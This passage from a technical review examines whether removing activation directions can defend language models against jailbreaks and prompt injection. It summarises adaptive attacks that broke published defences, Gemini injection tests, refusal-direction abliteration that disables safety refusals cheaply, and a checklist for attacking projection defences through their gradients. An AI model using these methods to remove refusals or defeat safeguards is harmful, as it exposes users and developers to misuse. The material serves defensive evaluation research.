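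Bolukbasi and colleagues measured success along the direction they removed, where the projection guarantees success. Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP partly in response to this failure. But recovering a concept with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses it, so this case is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the others.

### What survived, and what it cost

Athalye and colleagues could not undermine the claims of two of the nine defences, both of which used adversarial training. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model during training, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and repeats. This method does not assume which directions attacks use, because the search can target any weakness in the current model. The stronger of the two defences kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same size of attack that left PixelDefend with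 9%.

Adversarial training needs a lot of computation to reach that 47%. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) put it at roughly K times that of ordinary training, where K is the number of search steps per update, often 40 on MNIST. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 87% in Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited robustness to other kinds.

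The other defences that survived have certified bounds, which come with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study. One common approach limits how much each layer can amplify its input, then multiplies these limits to get a bound for the whole network. Johnson and Rim explain that this bound is usually far too high, because the worst-case directions of successive layers rarely line up. As a result, the network is constrained more than necessary and loses some of its ability to fit the data.

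Some newer image defences still use projection, but alongside adversarial training. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASD, which protects systems that detect people in photographs from printed patches and patterned clothing that make the wearer invisible to the detector. ASD uses wavelets to split the image into coarse and fine detail, then blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong. Strictly speaking, this is a filter with a threshold, so it resembles JRS-Rem more than a plain projection.

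Three attacks targeted ASD, each designed with full knowledge of it. The most effective attack on ASD alone used a low-contrast pattern that stayed below the threshold, and it cut average precision, a score for how well the system finds people, to 58.78%. Adversarial training alone scored 55.46% against the same type of patch. ASD and adversarial training together scored 88.00% against the worst of the three attacks, not far below their 96% with no attack.

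Zhang and colleagues argue that anything faint enough to pass the filter must be a small change to the pixels, which adversarial training handles. But they prove the converse, that small pixel changes produce only faint detail. Repainting an area in one flat colour can change its pixels a lot and still leave no detail inside it. None of their three attacks exploited this gap with much success, but someone else's might. The combination also did much worse against camouflage clothing, scoring 54.64%. Still, its result is better than that of PixelDefend, which added nothing to adversarial training once Athalye and colleagues attacked the two together.

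Johnson and Rim tested projection against an attack that wasn't designed to account for it. For each MNIST image, they computed a small subspace of directions to which the network is especially sensitive, then removed that subspace from adversarial changes that a standard attack had already found. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing a random subspace of the same size only lowered it to 25.42%, so the sensitive directions clearly matter. But the test projected the attacker's change separately from the image, which a defender who receives only the finished image can't do. Johnson and Rim didn't propose the projection as a defence, and used the result to motivate a form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

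How much a projection reduces a model's performance depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that discarding dimensions suits image classifiers poorly, because they need rich information to tell many classes apart. A novelty detector only has to judge whether an image belongs to one familiar class, so it can discard much more. A chatbot has to answer questions about nearly everything, so it presumably needs at least as much information as a classifier.

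### Are language models different?

There is good reason to doubt that this record carries over to language models. An image attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient smoothly towards a mistake, but a text attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap might help. Athalye and colleagues could find an adversarial image on Defense-GAN's surface in under a minute, whereas GCG, the automated text attack described earlier, uses 256,000 queries for one suffix.

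The text attacker also needs more from the model. An attack on a digit classifier often succeeds if the model gives any of nine wrong answers, whereas an attacker making a harmful request needs several coherent, correct paragraphs. Any damage the attack does to the model's output therefore matters much more.

A more fundamental difference is that an image classifier needs all of its outputs, whereas a chatbot doesn't need to give harmful answers. A classifier must be able to output "bird" because some pictures are of birds, so an attacker can cause a misclassification using only outputs and features that the defender wants to keep. If a chatbot's harmful answers really depended on a separate direction, the defender could remove it without losing anything, and the attacker could no longer get those answers. Whether they do is an open question, since much of what goes into a harmful answer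 is ordinary knowledge that the defender wants the model to have.

On the other hand, text attackers can change their input more freely than image attackers. Most of the image attacks above had to be nearly invisible, and on CIFAR-10 the usual limit was 8 steps out of 256 in each colour value. A jailbreaker has no such limit and can rewrite the request entirely, split it into parts or wrap it in a story. This also makes certified bounds hard to transfer to text, because there is no obvious distance within which a defender could promise that every prompt is safe. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve language-model defences also show that discrete tokens have not protected other kinds of defence.

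The objection about tokens also applies only to some attackers. Models that accept images let attackers make the same smooth changes to pixels that broke the image defences, and JRS-Rem is meant to protect such models. An attacker who holds the weights can adjust the weights as finely as any pixel. For an attacker who supplies fine-tuning data, the backdoor case is a closer comparison than adversarial images.

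The defenders in the image and backdoor cases mostly made the same mistake of assuming that future attacks would have to show up where existing ones did. Wei and colleagues' jailbreak direction has some of this weakness, because they estimated it from jailbreaks that already worked on undefended models. Arditi and colleagues had a better kind of evidence for the refusal direction than there was for the PCA detectors, because adding and removing the direction changed what the model did. But that doesn't rule out other ways for the model to reach the same behaviour, any one of which would be enough for an informed attacker.

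## How should a projection defence be tested?

Several of the broken image defences, including PixelDefend, had survived attacks by their own developers. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Researchers who specialise in breaking defences have developed ways to tell which, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models.

### The standards of 2019 and 2020

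Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Ordinary testing is bad at showing this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

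An attack that goes beyond the threat model doesn't refute the defence. For example, if a company claims that a projection protects its hosted chatbot, someone who downloads a similar model and deletes the projection hasn't disproved that claim. But the company also can't use its tests on the hosted chatbot to argue that releasing the weights would be safe.

Many of the specific checks from Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks, one of which should be stronger. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can make larger changes should succeed more often. If the stronger attack does worse, it probably has a bug. They also ask defenders to release their code, because Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still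 pass every check.

Researchers took up the general advice quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all thirteen, although almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks.

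The developers' attacks were usually too complicated. Some developers reused an attack that broke an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Others added extra terms to the attack's objective, the score that the search tries to improve, or used an objective that didn't track success, so that even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defended system. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

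### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, most researchers testing defences for language models had gone back to using lists of old jailbreaks or standard attacks, such as GCG, run on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. In October 2025, they published attacks on twelve defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

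The defences fall into four groups. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, while Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Some defences target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email.

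Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, a second language model proposed prompts and learned from how well they scored. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the best attempts so far. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

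Seven of the defences went through the same prompt-injection benchmark with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results are easy to compare:

| Defence | Benchmark's stock attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
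| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The stock attack was weak. Against a different model, GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded even without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could have added any defence to GPT-5 Mini, run the stock attack, and reported a perfect score.

PIGuard gave some protection but cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Knowledge of a defence can make an attack more likely to succeed. Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

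The other defences did no better. The search raised attackers' success rate against MetaSecAlign from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tested against StruQ. Data Sentinel had reported almost no missed attacks, but attackers could make the model do a task of their choice instead, with over 80% accuracy.

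Circuit Breakers matters most here because it works on the model's internal representations. It trains the model to divert activations associated with harmful answers before they reach the output. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 100% of the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attack used no information about the model's activations. It scored prompts by combining the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer with a classifier's verdict on the reply.

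*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an earlier test that reached the same figure in a different way. With white-box access, Schwinn and Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models 100% of the time. They needed only three changes to an attack that the defence's developers had tried. The results show that a defence that acts on activations can have good reported results and still offer very little protection. They don't show that a projection would fail, because Circuit Breakers retrains the weights instead of subtracting a fixed direction.

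### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests by a developer on its own model. An attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar invitation to try to make Gemini reveal private information, such as the user's passport number.

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, against three automated attacks. They first tuned each attack on the undefended model, then tuned it again with the defence in place. The second, informed version did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. An informed attacker can always reuse the uninformed attack, so a true measure of security would never show the informed attacker doing worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences made successful attacks harder to find without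 removing the weakness, much as obfuscated gradients did for image models.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts built from old attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. They say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

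The training helped in some cases. In the email scenario, the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of an attack that adds random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero, but another attack worked 94.6% of the time. Anyone who had tried only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

### A test list for projection defences

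These standards translate into eight requirements for testing a projection.

1. Optimise the attack through the projection. If g is the gradient just after the projection, the gradient just before it is g − (v·g)v, so the search ignores changes that the defence would remove. If the defence only acts above a threshold, the tester also needs a smooth stand-in for the on-off switch, because the switch itself has no useful gradient.

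2. Let the attacker aim at the harmful answer and ignore the removed direction. A plain projection sets the component along v to zero whatever the attacker does, so penalising that component in the attack's objective only restricts the search. A penalty makes sense if the defence reacts to a threshold, but it has to suit the defence. JBShield flags a prompt only when a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal are both high. Its developers tested an attack that weakened the first signal and strengthened the second, and reported 0% success. Derya and Sunar pushed down the toxic signal and the refusal direction, left the jailbreak signal alone, and reached up to 53.4% on Llama-3-8B.

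3. Run the same attack with the projection switched off, and again with a random direction removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence means nothing. This control is particularly useful for projections, because from the outside, one that removed the only route to harmful answers looks the same as a broken attack.

4. Tune attacks for each request as well as universally. A universal attack, such as one suffix that works on every request, is the more worrying kind in practice because an attacker can find it once and reuse it cheaply. But it has to work everywhere at once, so its failure says little about an attacker with one particular request in mind. Testing single requests is expensive. At GCG's usual 256,000 queries per suffix, 100 requests would take 25.6 million queries.

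5. Raise the effort until success levels off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that nothing changes, and starting the search from at least ten random points. A flat line at zero isn't enough. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel, the score barely moved at first, then rose rapidly once the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked.

6. Treat an informed attack that does worse than an uninformed one as a failed search. The tester should fix the search, perhaps by starting it from the uninformed attack's best results, before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

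7. Count the best attack on each request, not the average attack. If one attack works on requests 1 to 5 out of ten and another works on requests 4 to 8, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets eight answers. Averages can be extremely misleading when people do the attacking. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, MELON protected a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. That sounds excellent, but the competitors beat every challenge in the study.

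8. Don't count incoherent answers as safety. A projection that damages the model will lower the attack success rate, because gibberish contains no usable instructions. Shi and colleagues make the same point about Gemini: a model that can't follow instructions well may resist attacks without being secure. Testers should report refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately, along with the model's performance on ordinary tasks. They should also read a sample of the answers themselves, since the search may learn to fool an automated judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

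Most of the list also applies to attackers who supply training data or hold the weights. An attacker who supplies data attacks through the projection by choosing examples with the filter on weight updates in mind. Effort is the number of examples for this attacker, and the number of training steps for one who holds the weights.

### Objections to testing this way

Real attackers may be much weaker than the ones in these tests, since few people who want a harmful answer can run a gradient search. But the strong attacks often required little money or few queries. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nasr and colleagues' successful searches on the prompt-injection benchmark typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

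The objection is stronger when an attack requires a lot of computation. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement that measures the refusal direction at several layers and token positions and flags unusual patterns. Their best white-box attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. A good test should report both the success rate and the computation required.

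A white-box test is worth running even though attackers rarely have white-box access to a hosted model. As Carlini and colleagues note, a defence that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand attackers with less access, but the reverse doesn't hold. The test may well overstate the danger to a company that keeps its weights private.

Attackers who knew how a defence worked have also succeeded without access to the model's weights. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 defence set-ups for AI agents that browse the web. The attacker controlled a pop-up on a page, had no access to weights or gradients, and got at most ten rounds of feedback. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. None of the defences projected activations, so the study doesn't show how well a projection would withstand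 an attacker who can only query the model. A company with a hosted model should test its defence against attackers with and without access to the weights, and report the two results separately.

The last objection is that no number of failed attacks proves a defence secure. There isn't really a reply to this, and Nasr and colleagues agree that a test can at best fail to show that the defence is broken.

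Still, some failed attacks are much better evidence of robustness than others, and researchers can be honest about which kind they have. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a steering defence against prompt injection by giving the attacker the exact vector and strength in use. One white-box attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Another tried to make the model use a legitimate tool with a value the attacker chose, and it failed. *CounterSteer* does not count this second failure as evidence of robustness, because the attack tried to force the tool call at a point in the output where none of 306 real compromises of that type had occurred. The model had always reasoned first in those cases, so the attack may have failed because it targeted the wrong point.

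Independent tests would also help, but they are rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-test existing defences. Until someone else has tried to break a projection defence, the attack success rate reported for it is best read as the minimum an attacker can achieve.

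## Is refusal carried by one direction or many?

Refusal is the best-studied case of a behaviour that depends on a direction in a language model's activations. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that switched refusal on and off in 13 chat models. Since then, other researchers have found cones of refusal directions, removed up to seven directions at once, and linked eleven kinds of refusal to eleven different directions. These studies mostly address different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Their findings may not apply to projection defences, which try to remove harmful behaviour rather than a safeguard.

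### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues tested five model families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After they removed the refusal direction from the weights, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of HarmBench requests and Qwen 14B to 84%. GCG does about as well on these models, but it searches for a new suffix for every request, while the weight edit is the same for all requests. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. Most scores on general-knowledge and maths tests barely changed.

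The results for the Llama-2 models were less clear. Llama-2 7B answered 80% of the requests without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message) but only 23% with it. The 70B version answered 63% without it and 4% with it. So even in the original study, whether one direction was enough depended on whether the model had a system prompt.

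Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their result leaves three questions open:

- How many directions can control refusal, so that pushing along any of them changes whether the model refuses?
- How many must someone remove to disable it?
- How many could a developer train a model to use?

### How many directions can control refusal?

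Quite a lot, according to Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of averaging activations, they start with a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until it has three properties. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it barely affects answers to harmless ones. They then look for several perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every mixture of them also works:

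r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

These mixtures form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

A model with only one mechanism for refusing can still have a cone of control directions. Suppose the later layers trigger refusal based on a single reading, the activation's component along w = (1, 0). The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are perpendicular, but adding ten units of either raises this reading, by 8 and 6 respectively, so both control refusal through the same readout. If a harmful request moves the activation straight along w, removing the first vector's component from the activation leaves 36% of the reading, and removing the second's leaves 64%. Either might be too little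 to trigger a refusal.

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

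Wollschläger and colleagues still found several directions that met this condition and controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, whereas removing several differences of means taken from different layers did not. This is good evidence that the independent directions do different things. But each was fairly weak, since it took removing four of them to beat removing the ordinary difference of means. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference of means, and they acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

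In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each category in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

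Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. The style of refusal did vary. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human. At the main settings the models refused almost everything, so differences would have been hard to see, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at weaker settings.

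To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features that are easier to interpret. All the categories shared a core of refusal features, and each also had features of its own. The shared core would explain why the directions act alike, and the other features would explain why they point different ways.

### How many directions must someone remove?

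Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that even if many directions can control refusal, disabling it may not require removing many. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) kept adding directions until further ones made little difference. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough. Three extraction methods also gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

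Two other studies suppressed refusal more effectively by removing several directions instead of one. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) used a self-organising map, an algorithm that spreads a grid of points over a cloud of data. They placed 16 points among the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average harmless activation from each to get 16 candidate directions. An automated search then selected two to seven of these to remove. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a nonlinear classifier on harmful and harmless prompts and removed the directions to which its output was most sensitive.

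The table gives attack success rates for some of their models. Piras and colleagues got the "one learned direction" using Wollschläger and colleagues' method, while Winninger got it from the new classifier. "Several" means up to seven directions for Piras and colleagues and five for Winninger.

| Model | Difference of means | One learned direction | Several directions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
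| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 1% | 59% | Piras and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 32% | 88% | Piras and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 92% | 96% | Piras and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 89% | 94% | Piras and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 73% | 94% | Winninger |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 20% | 73% | Winninger |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 6% | 19% | Winninger |

In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means was a poor choice of direction, and one better direction did almost as well as several. When Dang and Ngo edited the last layer of the same model, it mostly kept deflecting requests, even after centred ablation. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the contrast suggests that Dang and Ngo's edit fell short because they removed the wrong direction, or removed it in the wrong place, rather than because removing one direction can never be enough.

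Qwen3-8B is the clearest case where one direction was not enough. Winninger compared four ways of finding a single direction, and none got above 23%. Removing random directions didn't reduce refusal at all, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the improvement with three or five. (It may explain part of the result for Qwen3-1.7B, where removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%.)

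The extra directions in Qwen3-8B were bad at causing refusal. Adding the second produced some refusals before the text became nonsense, and adding the others had little or no effect. So a direction that is worth removing may be useless for causing refusal, and the two kinds have to be counted separately. Winninger isn't sure whether the weak results come from the model or from a mistake in the implementation.

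Piras and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that refusal uses several mechanisms than they first appear. They tried up to 512 combinations of directions on validation prompts but did no comparable search for the difference of means. The directions they removed were often close to each other and to the difference of means. If each is a slightly wrong estimate of the same readout, removing several could remove the part that any one would miss. Their 0% for Llama-2-7B is also uncertain, since they couldn't reproduce Arditi and colleagues' 23%.

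The choice of examples used to estimate a direction can matter as much as the number of directions. When Joad and colleagues removed their eleven directions from Gemma-2-9B one at a time and tested on prompts of every kind, no single removal stopped more than 14% of refusals. Removing one direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 81%, and the same approach stopped 70% in Llama-3-8B and 87% in Qwen-7B. Removing one direction can therefore stop most but not all refusals if the examples are varied enough. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed test on Gemma, where removing it stopped only 1.8% of refusals.

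The number of directions that carry refusal probably varies between models. Young tried to remove refusal from five pairs of older and newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With direction-based methods, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more. In the Gemma pair, the increase came from a set of malicious-code prompts, while the newer model kept less refusal on the public test sets. Testing a single pair on a single set of prompts could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

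### How many directions could a model learn to use?

The number of directions that carry refusal depends partly on the training data. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, and linked the concentration of refusal in few directions to training data in which refusals repeatedly start with the same words. If a model learns to begin every refusal with the same token, each training example pushes its activations in much the same direction.

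Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. For a set of vectors, this is their total squared length divided by the squared length along their strongest shared direction. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and 8 if they are spread equally over eight perpendicular directions. For the training targets, which record the first token of each refusal, there is an exact formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)

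The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 8 if eight openings are equally common. The network's activations don't have the same stable rank, but in Labunets's experiments, more varied openings tended to spread refusal over more directions and make removing a single one less effective. The next section covers a model that other researchers deliberately trained to hold refusal in ten directions.

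Kinds of refusal that don't come from safety training seem to involve more directions. When Wang and colleagues told their models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, removing five directions didn't reliably stop the refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that describing the activations took substantially more components when models mistakenly refused harmless requests than when they refused harmful ones. The single direction may therefore be a product of how developers train models to refuse harmful requests rather than a general feature of refusal. If so, other behaviours may not have a single direction.

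### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues suspected that their direction might represent "harm". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harm separately from refusal. They compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The tokens between these positions are formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Models refused much less often when these formatting tokens were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at these tokens.

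Zhao and colleagues then looked at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. The activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests by the end of the prompt. The difference of means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

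Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on their online summary objected that a model which answers "No" hasn't refused to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by bringing out words that the model associates with refusing.

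### From refusal to harm

Abliteration is harder when refusal runs through many directions, because the attacker has to find enough of them to disable it. But if harmful answers run through many directions, a projection defence is harder to build, since the defender has to find them all and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

None of the removal experiments involved an opponent. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal and then asked the model ordinary harmful questions, while nobody tried to restore refusal by another route. Their success shows what a model relies on in normal use, but a projection defence has to work after an attacker has looked for alternatives.

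It's also unclear what a "harmful direction" represents. A defender who compares harmful and harmless instructions, as Zhao and colleagues did, may find the direction the model uses to recognise harm. Removing it could weaken the model's own safeguards. The model first answered "Certainly" when asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, but answered "No" after Zhao and colleagues pushed its activations against this direction.

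A defender could instead compare jailbroken requests with refused ones, as Wei and colleagues do. But by the end of the prompt, the main difference between the two may be that the model is about to refuse one of them. In that case, the "jailbreak direction" is largely the refusal direction reversed. A plain projection treats a direction and its reverse identically, because (−v·h)(−v) = (v·h)v, so removing the jailbreak direction would also remove refusal, as abliteration does. To avoid this, a defence has to act only on components that point in the jailbreak direction, as JRS-Rem does.

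A third possibility is a direction that the model needs to write the harmful answer itself. Removing it would help the most, but none of these studies looks for such a direction or counts how many there might be. There are probably more of them than there are refusal directions, because refusals resemble each other, while instructions for making a poison have little in common with a phishing email. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction may vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A model probably needs at least as many directions to produce harmful content as to recognise it.

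Slightly more evidence exists about jailbreaks, though it mostly concerns how they suppress refusal. The one adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues analysed lowered Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer. Wei and colleagues' estimates were similar across datasets, which also suggests that known jailbreaks have much in common.

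Protecting only the best-known direction may not be enough, because an attacker who knows about other directions can suppress at least some of them through the prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues changed GCG's objective to also reward suffixes for suppressing one of their independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction from the activations did. The objective also rewarded suffixes for making the model start a compliant answer, so they may have worked partly through other directions.

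A defender also can't assume that the jailbreaks used to estimate a direction on one model will be the important ones for the next. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and compared how often each jailbreak prompt worked on them. The success rates had a correlation of 0.98 for two models built on the same pretraining run, and 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was still the best after a new pretraining run only 27% of the time. The study didn't measure how many directions jailbreaks use. That would require removing a harmful direction, attacking the model again through the projection, and repeating until the attacks stopped working.

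## What does a model learn when a direction is removed during training?

Training can stand in for the attacker when testing a projection defence. Suppose a developer removes a direction while the model is still learning, but the training data still reward the behaviour that direction supported. Gradient descent will then adjust the weights towards any other way of producing that behaviour. If the behaviour comes back, there must have been another way to produce it.

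### Birds without their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built the bird test described earlier so that a classifier could label the training pictures correctly from the background alone. In all 2,066 training pictures, land birds appeared over land and water birds over water. The test pictures showed each bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the classifier got only 51.6% right on its worst combination of bird and background.

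They estimated the background direction as a difference of means, using 64 birds that each appeared on both backgrounds. They compared two kinds of remedies. One removes the direction from the activations, by plain projection, INLP or LEACE. The other leaves the activations unchanged and adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the classifier's output depends on the direction. In a simple linear model, a very strong penalty has the same effect on training as a projection.

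When only the classifier on top of the frozen image model was trained, both remedies did nearly as well as training on a balanced set of pictures. When the image model was trained too, there were three outcomes.

**The background moved to a new direction.** A penalty fixed on the original direction stopped the classifier from depending on it, but the difference between land and water scenes drifted to a new direction, which the penalty did not affect.

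The background can be truly erased, at least just before the output. One penalty multiplied how much the output depends on the direction by how far the activation extends along it, so making either one zero satisfies the penalty. Training reduced the second, and the average activations for land and water scenes merged. After the most accurate penalties, even a newly trained nonlinear classifier could no longer detect the background at the last layer. The same was true after projection, INLP and LEACE.

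**The background took a nonlinear form** when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9, partway through the model. On the ranking measure that He and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing, the original direction scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear classifier scored 0.59, but a nonlinear classifier scored above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for the two kinds of scene equal, as its theorem guarantees, but the activations for each kind still spread around that average in different directions. Within two layers, the model had turned this difference back into something a linear classifier could read.

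A defender who checked only layer 9 with a linear classifier would have concluded that the background was gone.

### How a removed feature grows back

Fel and colleagues explain the move to a new direction with a small linear model. Its input contains some wanted features and one unwanted feature, u. An encoder multiplies the input by a matrix W to get an activation, a projection P removes the direction that carries u, and an output layer takes the dot product of what is left with a vector w. Let δ be the prediction minus the correct answer, and let W_u be the direction along which the encoder writes u. Gradient descent then changes W_u at this rate:

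rate of change of W_u = −(Pw) × E[δu]

Pw is the part of the output layer's vector that remains after the projection. E[δu] is the error multiplied by u, averaged over the training examples.

When a model has finished training, its errors are uncorrelated with every input feature, so E[δu] is zero and W_u stays constant. Projection removes u's contribution from the prediction, so the error now contains it and E[δu] is no longer zero. Neither factor depends on how much of u still gets through, so regrowth begins at the next training step even if the removal was perfect.

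For example, suppose the correct answer is 2c + u, where c is a wanted feature. Let c and u be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The encoder writes c along (1, 0) and u along (0, 1), and w = (2, 1).

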